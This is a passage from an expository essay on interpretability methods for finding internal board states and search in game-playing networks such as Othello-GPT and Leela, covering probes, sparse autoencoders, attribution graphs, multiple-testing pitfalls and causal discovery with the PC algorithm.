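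They also tested whether the network used this board. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and repeated the adjustment in the later layers. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, averaging 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

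This was strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, because the researchers had compared their probes with probes on a random network and then intervened on the model's activations. But their conclusion about the format of the board representation was wrong.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work almost perfectly if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. These are the best accuracies at any layer in the two studies:

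| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

To see why the original labels defeated a linear probe, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

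c = m × t

| Whose disc (m) | Who is to move (t) | Colour (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

If these four cases are equally common, neither m nor t correlates with c. The best weighted sum of the two gives both zero weight and always predicts 0, even though together they determine the colour exactly. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. Nanda suggests in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the earlier nonlinear probe had learned to do this. When Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, which keeps t constant, the probe was close to perfect even with the old labels.

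The linear probe for black and white still got three quarters of its answers right, but this was no evidence that the network had computed which discs had changed colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated a "floor", the accuracy that simple facts about the input can achieve without the network. Using only which player had placed each disc and how long ago, and ignoring every later change of colour, gave an accuracy of 0.80. Garg's linear probe for black and white reached only 0.74. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor was 0.81 and the linear probe reached 0.99.

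The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the older, more complicated method. Removing a disc left 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same probe accuracies and finds that the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network.

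These results support the original study's main claim, that the network has an internal board and uses it, and overturn only the claim about nonlinearity. Nanda and colleagues blame the mistake on "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the natural labels for somebody watching a game, but Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for each.

### How far Othello-GPT relies on heuristics

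The network does more than work out the position and then find the legal moves, which is the simple algorithm that decoding and editing the board suggest. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest where the logit lens gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end.

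One explanation is that the network has shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. The probes might also miss some squares that the network has worked out correctly, but the pattern persisted when the researchers required only 90 per cent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal. Editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. So the network probably uses the board together with other methods.

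Many of OthelloGPT's neurons also behave like narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier researchers had found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron pushes the model's internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. Occupied squares don't guarantee that any discs change colour, so the rule is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it.

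Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicted its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing rule-like neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, whereas removing the neurons greatly reduced it.

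Singh and colleagues then tested specific rules. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line, for example, or because of a row. They switched off the neurons associated with one pattern, then compared cases where that pattern made the move legal with cases where a different pattern did. For squares outside the centre, the move lost at least 90 per cent of its probability in 34.4 per cent of the first group and 7.9 per cent of the second. The rules therefore matter, but in most cases the move kept more than 10 per cent of its original probability. They accept that they are missing other mechanisms.

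The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites later work by Vafa and colleagues showing that this network may predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small fraction of the moves in its games with other legal moves makes it produce mostly invalid games.

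Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a network can predict legal moves and have a board state that probes can read, yet rely on memorised patterns. The warning is reasonable, but the championship network had already looked weaker in the original study, where 5.17 per cent of its predictions were illegal and the nonlinear probe's error never fell below 9.4 per cent. Cao and colleagues find that the version trained on random games mostly follows the rules, but the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58.

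### What a probe for search assumes

Researchers probing Othello networks chose the wrong labels even though they knew exactly what the board should look like, and with search they don't know what the network should be storing. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 10 of a chess network to read candidate moves from their target squares, using a large collection of ordinary positions. This test depends on at least five assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

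The options the network searches over may not be moves. It might compare threats, or it might store sets of reachable points, as the small graph networks did, without representing a complete path. *Searching for Searching for Search* considers looking for one specific kind of search and warns that this fails if the network's search doesn't match any process that seems reasonable to people.

Leela's earlier layers may also store the options on squares other than each move's target square. The target square is a sensible place to look because Leela computes its final move scores partly from there. But the transformer that found paths through trees stored partial paths at input positions it no longer needed, which few people would have guessed in advance.

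A linear probe can fail here in the same way as it did in Othello. Suppose a network compares a knight move with another move by placing them in two slots. It stores d, the first slot's score minus the second's, and o, which is 1 if the knight move is in the first slot and −1 if it is in the second. The knight move's advantage is then o × d. If the knight move is equally likely to be in either slot, whatever its advantage, a linear probe for that advantage finds nothing. The network would still be comparing the two moves, and linear probes trained to predict d and o could recover both.

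Testing a single layer may not be enough, whether with a probe or an intervention. The network might compare moves in layer 6 in simple positions and layer 12 in complicated ones, so a probe on layer 10 would miss many of the comparisons. In intervention experiments on Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues got the best results by editing five layers in succession, because later layers could otherwise recover information about the old board. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers to change the predictions, although Nanda had earlier made a single edit work in a few positions. A researcher who edited only one layer might have concluded that the network didn't use its representation of the board.

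Finally, the network may search only on some inputs. Suppose it compares moves in 5 per cent of positions, where a probe identifies the second-best candidate 95 per cent of the time, and that correlated features let the probe succeed 20 per cent of the time elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is then

0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.75%

This is barely above 20 per cent, and a researcher could easily dismiss the difference. The Leela studies reduced this problem by selecting puzzles that a weak network couldn't solve, but their results applied only to such puzzles.

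If each of the five assumptions independently had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only about 33 per cent. The 0.3 in the Bayes example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

### Stating the assumptions and trying rivals

A researcher can at least write down the exact hypothesis an experiment tests before running it, such as "In puzzles where the two best moves are close, layer 10 stores a score for each of them, as a direction in the activations on its target square." If the test fails, the researcher knows which hypothesis failed and can change any part of it for the next test. Writing it down also makes it harder to report the failure as evidence against search in general.

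Researchers can write down only the assumptions they notice. Li and colleagues knew that a linear probe assumed linearity, so they also tried a nonlinear one. The assumption that discs should be labelled black or white was much harder to notice. Nanda found the right labels by examining the network and noticing that some neurons fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on one player's turn, and to the opposite colours on the other's.

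Researchers can also test rival formats against each other. Nanda reports, second-hand, that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello studies, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Unlike Wattenberg's view, Olah's implied that there should be some set of labels that a linear probe could read and that researchers could edit by adding a direction. Researchers found such a set.

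The large gap between linear and nonlinear probes was a useful clue here. It may mean that the network stores the property nonlinearly, that the nonlinear probe is computing the property rather than reading it from the network, or that the labels are a poor match for what the network stores. Trying other labels is an easy way to check the last possibility, although nobody has a complete list of them.

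Testing more formats makes negative results stronger evidence against search. In the Bayes example, suppose that a second test covers a different format that also has probability 0.3, and that correlated features affect the two tests independently. Two negative results then lower the probability of search from 0.5 to 0.33. But the chance of at least one positive result from a network that doesn't search rises from 0.4 to 0.64, so a researcher who tries many formats and reports only the one that worked will often be wrong. Comparing each probe with a floor like Garg's would help, since researchers can calculate it from the positions and labels alone.

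### Trying the method where the answer is known

Researchers can also run their method on networks whose algorithm they already know. One way to get such a network is to write out an algorithm and use software to compile it into a transformer's weights. Singh and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lindner and colleagues that showed how to build networks with fully known internal mechanisms.

For search, a researcher could compile one network that scores three moves and picks the best, and another that reaches the same answers using fixed rules. A good test should detect search in the first but not the second. Repeating this with many pairs would give estimates of two numbers in the Bayes example, the 0.9 chance of detecting search in the right format and the 0.4 chance of a false alarm. Compiling the same search in several formats would also show which ones the test misses.

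This would not help estimate the remaining probability, the 0.3 chance that a trained network searches in a format the test can detect. As Singh and colleagues point out, building networks by hand doesn't show how naturally trained networks solve their tasks. Compiled networks might also be unusually tidy, so a method could do well on them and fail on a network like Leela.

For some tasks, researchers can calculate the best score any probe could achieve on a trained network. Garg trained small transformers on one such task, combining the results of several scientific studies. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. After allowing for what simple facts about the input could predict, the probe recovered 78 per cent of the available information before the change and 82 per cent after it. A researcher who saw only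 the raw scores would have wrongly concluded that the network's representation had got worse.

Kees and janus suggest auditing games as another check. One team plants a property in a network, and a second team tries to discover it without being told what it is. The second team can't design its test around the answer, so the game also tests whether that team thinks of the right format.

However, search would be hard to plant. The first team could train a network on a task that seems to require search, but the network might learn heuristics instead, and then neither team would know the right answer. Compiling part of the network would solve this but make the network less like a trained one. A planted mechanism might also be easier to find than one that developed gradually alongside the rest of the network.

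Testing on networks that researchers have already reconstructed is a compromise, because these networks learned their algorithms through training but the reconstructions are incomplete. Researchers could test whether a new method for finding search picks out the channels that carry competing paths in the Sokoban agent. For similar tests on Othello-GPT, Singh and colleagues released a tool that lists the neurons implementing a given rule. The list has no good rule for more than half of the neurons in layer 5, so a method that finds something extra there may be right.

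### In defence of narrow hypotheses

Narrow hypotheses are still useful because they can fail, and the way they fail may be informative. The broad claim that a network searches somewhere, in some form, is almost impossible to refute, because any failed test can be blamed on the format it assumed. The poor results with black and white left a solvable puzzle, and Nanda reached the main results in about 20 hours of work.

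Positive results from tests of narrow hypotheses can also be strong evidence. In the Bayes example, a positive result was weak evidence because correlated features could easily cause one. The more precise a hypothesis is, the less likely those features are to produce the outcome it predicts. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent instead of 40, a positive result raised the probability of search to 0.86, even though the test still covered only three in ten of the ways a network might search.

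Jenner and colleagues began their Leela research with a narrow hypothesis about which squares store information about a future move. If they had been wrong, they would have learned little about look-ahead in general. But they had picked out the third move's target square in advance, so the large effect of patching it was hard to dismiss as a chance finding among 64 squares. Testing whether Leela compares different lines of play would require a separate hypothesis about how the network stores and scores them.

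## High-bandwidth measurement of activations, or "firehose" interpretability

Researchers need some idea of what a network might be doing before they can write down a narrow hypothesis. With search they often have none, so Kees and janus proposed "firehose interpretability", which means spending less effort on yes-or-no tests and more on instruments that record many properties of a network at once. Their argument comes from John Wentworth's *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), a post about experiments in general.

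### Wentworth's two laws

Wentworth once worked for a startup that tested changes to its sign-up pages by showing different versions to different visitors. Later, while investigating why daily sign-ups varied so much, he found in the server logs that slow page loads mattered far more than anything the company had tested. Some of the experiments had really measured the effect of this delay. For instance, swapping two screens hid the delay better because visitors saw an extra screen before the slow one, but the company had concluded that visitors cared more about one screen's content. Wentworth admits in a footnote that he invented the post's figures for these effects because he had forgotten the real ones.

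His first law of experiment design is "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring". He applies it especially to "one-bit" experiments, which answer a single yes-or-no question. These can provide at most one bit of information, and he argues that they usually provide almost none about the intended question, because the outcome depends on something the experimenter hadn't considered. The invented probe for candidate moves discussed earlier, which provided 0.016 bits, is an example.

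The second law is that measuring enough different things may reveal what an experiment was actually measuring. Wentworth illustrates it with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman about a researcher who wanted rats to go through the third door from wherever he released them. The rats kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He painted the doors alike, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats still knew the door. They recognised it by the sound of the floor, and he could stop them only by putting the corridor in sand. The story doesn't fit the law very well, because the researcher mostly made narrow interventions, removing one possible cue at a time.

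Wentworth adds that if we understand an experiment well enough to be sure what it measures, we can usually predict the result and therefore learn nothing. This goes too far, because researchers can know exactly what a vaccine trial measures and still not know whether the vaccine works.

Wentworth's argument about instruments is stronger. Edward Jenner's trial of the first vaccine produced only that vaccine. The next came almost a century later from Louis Pasteur's work with a microscope, which soon led to several more. Wentworth infers that a lack of instruments holds science back more often than a lack of individual experiments, and suggests that the same may be true of interpretability. Kees and janus also use the microscope as an example. If researchers don't know which questions to ask about a network, or which concepts to use in asking them, a better way to observe the network may help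 more than another test.

A network's activations are already fully visible, unlike bacteria before the microscope. For one chess position, a researcher can save all 15 × 64 × 768 = 737,280 numbers in Leela's residual stream. It is hard to turn these numbers into something a person can understand, and every instrument for doing so relies on assumptions.

### What the instruments record

The simplest instrument is the logit lens, applied at every layer. In a 15-layer chess network with 30 legal moves, this gives 450 scores per position without anyone having to choose a label first. The lens revealed Leela's forgotten puzzles, which would have looked like ordinary failures to a researcher who checked only the final move. But the lens is reliable only if earlier layers store their preferences in the format that the output layer reads. It also scores only options that the network can output,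 so if a network compared threats, the lens would miss the comparison until it affected the network's moves.

Sparse autoencoders can find features that aren't possible outputs. An autoencoder takes the activations x at one point in the network, converts them into a much longer list z, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are called latents. In the basic version, f replaces negative values with zero. Each latent has its own direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the average of

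‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents' activations, so a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer latents at a time and reconstruct less accurately. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents to represent 2,304 activations in one of Google's Gemma models, with 80 to 320 latents active at once.

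*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists the assumptions behind this method: the network stores concepts as directions that add together, only a few concepts are active at a time, and a sparser description is more meaningful. The reconstruction also loses information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

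Autoencoders have produced findings nobody was looking for. Several groups noticed latents that were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and some on more than 50 per cent, although training had pushed them all to be sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these are real features of the network, including some that track a token's position in the text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were testing whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They found from the latents that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A probe could have used this difference to tell the examples apart, so the team removed it.

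An attribution graph adds the connections between features. Researchers replace part of the network with a dictionary of features, such as the cross-layer transcoder that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and keep the largest contributions. In the rhyming experiment, the researchers chose the question but didn't have to guess in advance that "rabbit" and "habit" would both be active at the line break.

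The graph relies on the assumptions behind its dictionary, and on the simplified network reaching its answer by the same steps as the original. The standard method takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so a graph can show what information moved between two positions without explaining why the network attended to one position rather than another. If a network compared candidates by choosing which one to attend to, the graph could miss the comparison.

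Other methods describe activations in words. Since nobody can inspect tens of thousands of latents by hand, researchers have a language model read passages in which a latent is active and propose a description, such as "names of rivers". They then test whether a model can use the description to tell where the latent is active. Researchers can also skip the dictionary by inserting activations into a language model's input and asking it what they contain, a more open-ended version of what Pal and colleagues did with GPT-J. These methods can only report what can be described fairly briefly in words. The describing model may also guess, much as an oversized probe can compute a label itself, and it could easily write a plausible account of a network weighing two moves when the network is not doing so.

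### Autoencoders and random weights

Sparse autoencoders are the most thoroughly tested of these instruments, and the results suggest that latents should not be trusted just because they look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

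A possible explanation for the control result is that even in a random network, a word produces similar activations each time it appears, so a latent can respond to that one word and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues found that latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models' deeper layers, but not in the random copies'. The autoencoders had therefore picked up a difference between the networks that the usual score didn't reflect.

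Chess may be different from language. Heap and colleagues cite 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that concepts in language tend to be rare, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be. If so, comparing a trained network with a random one is more informative for chess than for language, but the autoencoder's sparsity assumption is less likely to hold for chess.

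Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version they fixed the latents' directions at random values, in another they fixed the weights that decide when each latent is active, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the paper's main results:

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
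|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for studies of search because it means edits can work even with partly random directions. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a latent is one of the network's own units.

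But "partly random" leaves room for learning. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If a real feature is at right angles to the starting point, a direction made of 0.8 times the starting point plus 0.6 times the feature is within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. This version could have learned a good deal about real features. The comparison shows that the tests are poor at separating good dictionaries from bad ones, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders find nothing.

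An experiment on artificial data gives more direct evidence. Korznikov and colleagues invented 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 activations, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

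Features involved in search might well be rare. For example, one might represent a particular kind of refutation and be active only in positions where the network compares moves. An autoencoder could reconstruct most of a chess network's activations and still miss that feature.

### Autoencoders compared with plain probes

If latents correspond to the network's concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead than one that reads raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. It compared a researcher who could choose among five ordinary probing methods with one who could also choose probes on latents. Each picked the method that did best on validation data and was scored on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher picked a latent probe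 for 14 tasks and did slightly worse on average. Latent probes also gave no consistent advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or changed inputs.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, the project also led to the unplanned discovery of a latent that identified grammatical sentences more accurately than a standard dataset's official labels. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods exposed faults in datasets about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

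The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion. Probes on single autoencoder latents couldn't fit the training examples of harmful requests. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did worse than plain linear probes on new kinds of request. The team lowered the priority of autoencoder research but kept the method for exploring unexplained behaviour.

These comparisons suit probes because every task came with labels. Exploration is for cases where nobody knows the right labels, so an autoencoder that loses to a probe on a labelled task may still be useful for finding search. More worryingly, when Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, these probes also did significantly worse on new kinds of request. The autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information, so researchers could not recover it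 by examining the latents.

### A complete recording of a microprocessor

Even a perfect recording may not reveal how a system works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers fully understand. A simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

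In one experiment, they removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing some of the rest stopped only one game. A naive researcher might call a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", although it performs some simple operation, such as part of an addition, that the other games didn't need. They also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but the five they show have no direct role in setting it.

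Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They also estimated which parts of the chip influence others. This correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but it missed some influence in the other direction. Each analysis found real structure, but none revealed the basic design, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

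The test was harsh in some ways, because the chip only started the games and never played them, and the researchers couldn't run their own programs to isolate one operation. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. They also suggest that researchers could find an adding circuit if they understood binary numbers and could control its inputs.

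The recordings included any additions the chip performed, but recognising one requires the concept of an adder and suitable inputs. Search in a neural network is probably hard to recognise for the same reason. The researchers who reconstructed the Sokoban agent could inspect all its channels, but they also knew what path-finding algorithms look like. Recording more of Leela's activations would not be enough by itself to identify which of them compare two moves.

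### Whether a hypothesis gets in the way

A hypothesis may also stop researchers from noticing things. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took in a day. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what they could conclude from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla.

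Students without a hypothesis were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30 per cent of the students with hypotheses had found it, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 67 per cent of those without had, a little over twice the share. The study also had only 33 students (p = 0.034). Those with hypotheses had three extra tasks, so they may have skipped the plot because they had more to do rather than because the hypotheses narrowed their attention.

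In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that a gorilla has no scientific relevance to health data, just as a gorilla-shaped cloud has none for a meteorologist. They argue more broadly that no exploration is free of hypotheses. They compare research tools to fishing nets, since choosing a net involves guessing what is worth catching and where it might be.

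Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that they had used the gorilla only to check whether students had plotted the data. They accepted that exploration needs background knowledge, but reserved "hypothesis" for an idea that someone sets out to test. Felin and colleagues answered in *Data bias* (2021) that data become meaningful only in response to human questions and theories.

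Much of this dispute is about what counts as a hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher are right that people can find a pattern without having predicted it. But the net comparison applies well to their own experiment. Students found the gorilla by plotting one variable against the other, and they would have missed it if they had charted steps and body mass index separately. Similarly, a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder without any theory of search still assumes that the relevant features are sparse and linear.

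### Chance findings

One reader of *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* objected that the more variables researchers measure, the more of them will correlate by chance. If a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link with some property of search, and none has a real link, about 500 will still pass a 5 per cent significance threshold. The same test on the Gemma model, with 73,728 latents at each of its 26 layers, would give about 96,000 false positives.

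Now suppose that 20 of the 10,000 features do have a real link, and that the test detects each with probability 0.8. Retesting the features that passed on fresh data gives, on average:

| Dataset | Real links that pass | False positives that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 499 |
| Second | 13 | 25 |
| Third | 10 | 1 |

After the first dataset, only 3 per cent of the apparent discoveries are real. After the third, about 90 per cent are real, but half the real links have been lost. The researcher could also divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005. This keeps the chance of any false positives to about 5 per cent, but it misses weaker links.

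Neither remedy removes correlated features, such as material in the king-safety example, because those correlations are real and hold in fresh data too.

### The choice of units

An autoencoder can also divide a network's computation in misleading ways. Suppose a chess network has one direction, c, for a move that gives check, and another, k, for a knight fork of king and queen, where c and k are orthogonal unit vectors. Every such fork gives check, so the activations are c + k for a fork and c for any other check.

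An autoencoder could learn one latent for c and one for k. Both would have an activation of 1 on a fork, giving a sparsity term of 2λ. It could instead learn one latent for c and one for the combined direction (c + k)/√2. The second latent alone would then reconstruct a fork perfectly with an activation of √2, giving a sparsity term of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the "check" latent is inactive on forks. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent that a fork gives check.

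This is called feature absorption. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with "e" that doesn't activate on "elephant". They also describe feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a latent for cats with several for different breeds. "Candidate move" could therefore appear as one latent or as hundreds, depending on the size of the dictionary.

An autoencoder's latents also depend on its training data. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had them. One trained on ordinary chess games might lack latents for the difficult tactical positions where search would be most useful. A pattern that appears with several dictionaries and in the logit lens is less likely to be an artifact of how one method decomposes activations.

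### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Yanai and Lercher recommend alternating between exploration and testing, and describe a cancer study that worked this way. The researchers first looked for evidence that tumours progress through known cell states over time, and found little. The same data contained an unusual and poorly understood state, so they collected new data to check that it existed and investigate what it did.

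For search in a chess network, the procedure might be:

1. Divide the positions into an exploration set and a test set before looking at either, and keep positions from the same game together.
2. On the exploration set, run the logit lens at every layer, record the active latents, and draw attribution graphs for a few positions. Do the same for a network with random weights, and be suspicious of any pattern that appears in both.
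3. Turn a promising pattern into a prediction about an edit. If a latent seems to lower a move's score when the opponent can refute it, switching the latent off should raise that move's score and leave the others alone.
4. Make the edit on the test set, and compare it with edits to other latents that are about equally active. Report how many predictions were tested, including those that failed.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because even partly random directions can produce successful edits. If the prediction fails, the researcher can return to the exploration set for another idea. Each additional prediction checked on the same test set adds another chance of a false positive, so some positions are worth holding back for later tests.

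This procedure doesn't require guessing how a network stores its options, but the instruments must still show them in some form. An exploration that finds no sign of moves being compared is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't search. The study of Leela's forgotten puzzles followed part of this procedure by reading every layer first and then removing attention weights, with matched controls. It made those edits on puzzles already selected with the lens, so a further test would be to fix the selection rule and the predicted effects, then repeat the edits on new puzzles.

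## Inferring causes from correlations among many activations

High-bandwidth measurement produces correlations, and researchers usually need interventions to tell which are causal. Kees and janus hoped that measuring enough variables would sometimes make intervention unnecessary, so that researchers could build a causal model of a network without the side effects of editing it. Wentworth makes the same argument in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. He credits Pearl's work on causality and adds that "the more variables, the better we can nail down causality".

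Suppose researchers record an internal score for each of two chess moves, a and b, and find that when a's score is high, b's score in a later layer tends to be low. This correlation alone doesn't show whether the network is comparing the moves. One score may be suppressing the other, as competing directions do in the Sokoban agent. Or the network may score each move separately, and positions that favour one move tend to be bad for the other.

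### How a third variable can help

We toss two fair coins, A and B, and set C to 1 if at least one of them lands heads. Knowing only B doesn't change the probability that A is heads, which is 1/2. If we know that C is 1, three equally likely cases remain (heads and tails, tails and heads, and two heads). A is heads in two of them, so the probability is 2/3. If we also learn that B is heads, two cases remain and the probability falls to 1/2. If we instead learn that B is tails, A must be heads.

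So A and B are independent overall but become dependent once we know their common effect. A chain or a common cause leaves the opposite pattern:

| Structure | A and B overall | A and B with C held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect: A → C ← B | Independent | Dependent |
| Chain: A → C → B | Dependent | Independent |
| Common cause: A ← C → B | Dependent | Independent |

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them doesn't change the probabilities of the other. We can use patterns of conditional independence to identify a common effect, but not to distinguish a chain from a common cause or to tell which way a chain runs.

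In the chess example, a useful third variable would be a feature F that affects move a's score and has no other connection to move b. F should correlate with b's score if a's score suppresses b's, and should be independent of it if the network scores the moves separately.

### The PC algorithm

The Peter-Clark (PC) algorithm applies this reasoning to many variables. Its main steps, most of which *Beyond All-to-All* (2025) sets out in detail, are:

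1. Link every variable to every other, without directions.
2. Test each linked pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then two, and so on. If a test finds independence, remove the link and record which variables were fixed.
3. Find cases where A and B have no link but both link to C. If C was not among the variables held fixed when A and B came out independent, point both arrows at C.
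4. Add any directions that follow from these, for example because the opposite direction would create a loop.

In the coin example, A and B are independent when nothing is held fixed, so both arrows point at C. In a chain, A and B are independent only when C is held fixed, so the links stay undirected. The output may therefore represent several graphs that fit the data equally well.

The true graph is in that set if the independence tests make no errors and the algorithm's assumptions hold. *Recursive Causal Discovery* (2024) lists PC among the methods that require causal sufficiency, meaning that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) adds faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel.

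To see what cancellation does, take an invented network in which a threat T lowers a move's score S directly, but also activates a defence feature D that raises it:

D = T + e
S = D − T + n

Here e and n are unrelated variation. Substituting the first line into the second gives S = e + n, so the threat and the score are independent even though the threat affects the score in two ways. PC therefore removes the link between them and points both remaining arrows at D. This wrongly makes the score a cause of the defence feature, but nothing in the output would look wrong. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) similarly warns that a result with no conflicts or ambiguities can still be mistaken.

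Exact cancellation may be rare, but with limited data, effects that nearly cancel can look like independence. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) reports that in bad cases the number of variables must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of samples. Doubling the variables could then require more than squaring the number of samples. This is a serious problem for Wentworth's claim, because extra variables provide more patterns to use but also more chances for a test to go wrong.

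### Why activations are a difficult case

These methods rely on each variable having some variation of its own, which a network's activations normally lack. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that the only randomness comes from the choice of input, and that fixing the input and the intervention determines every activation.

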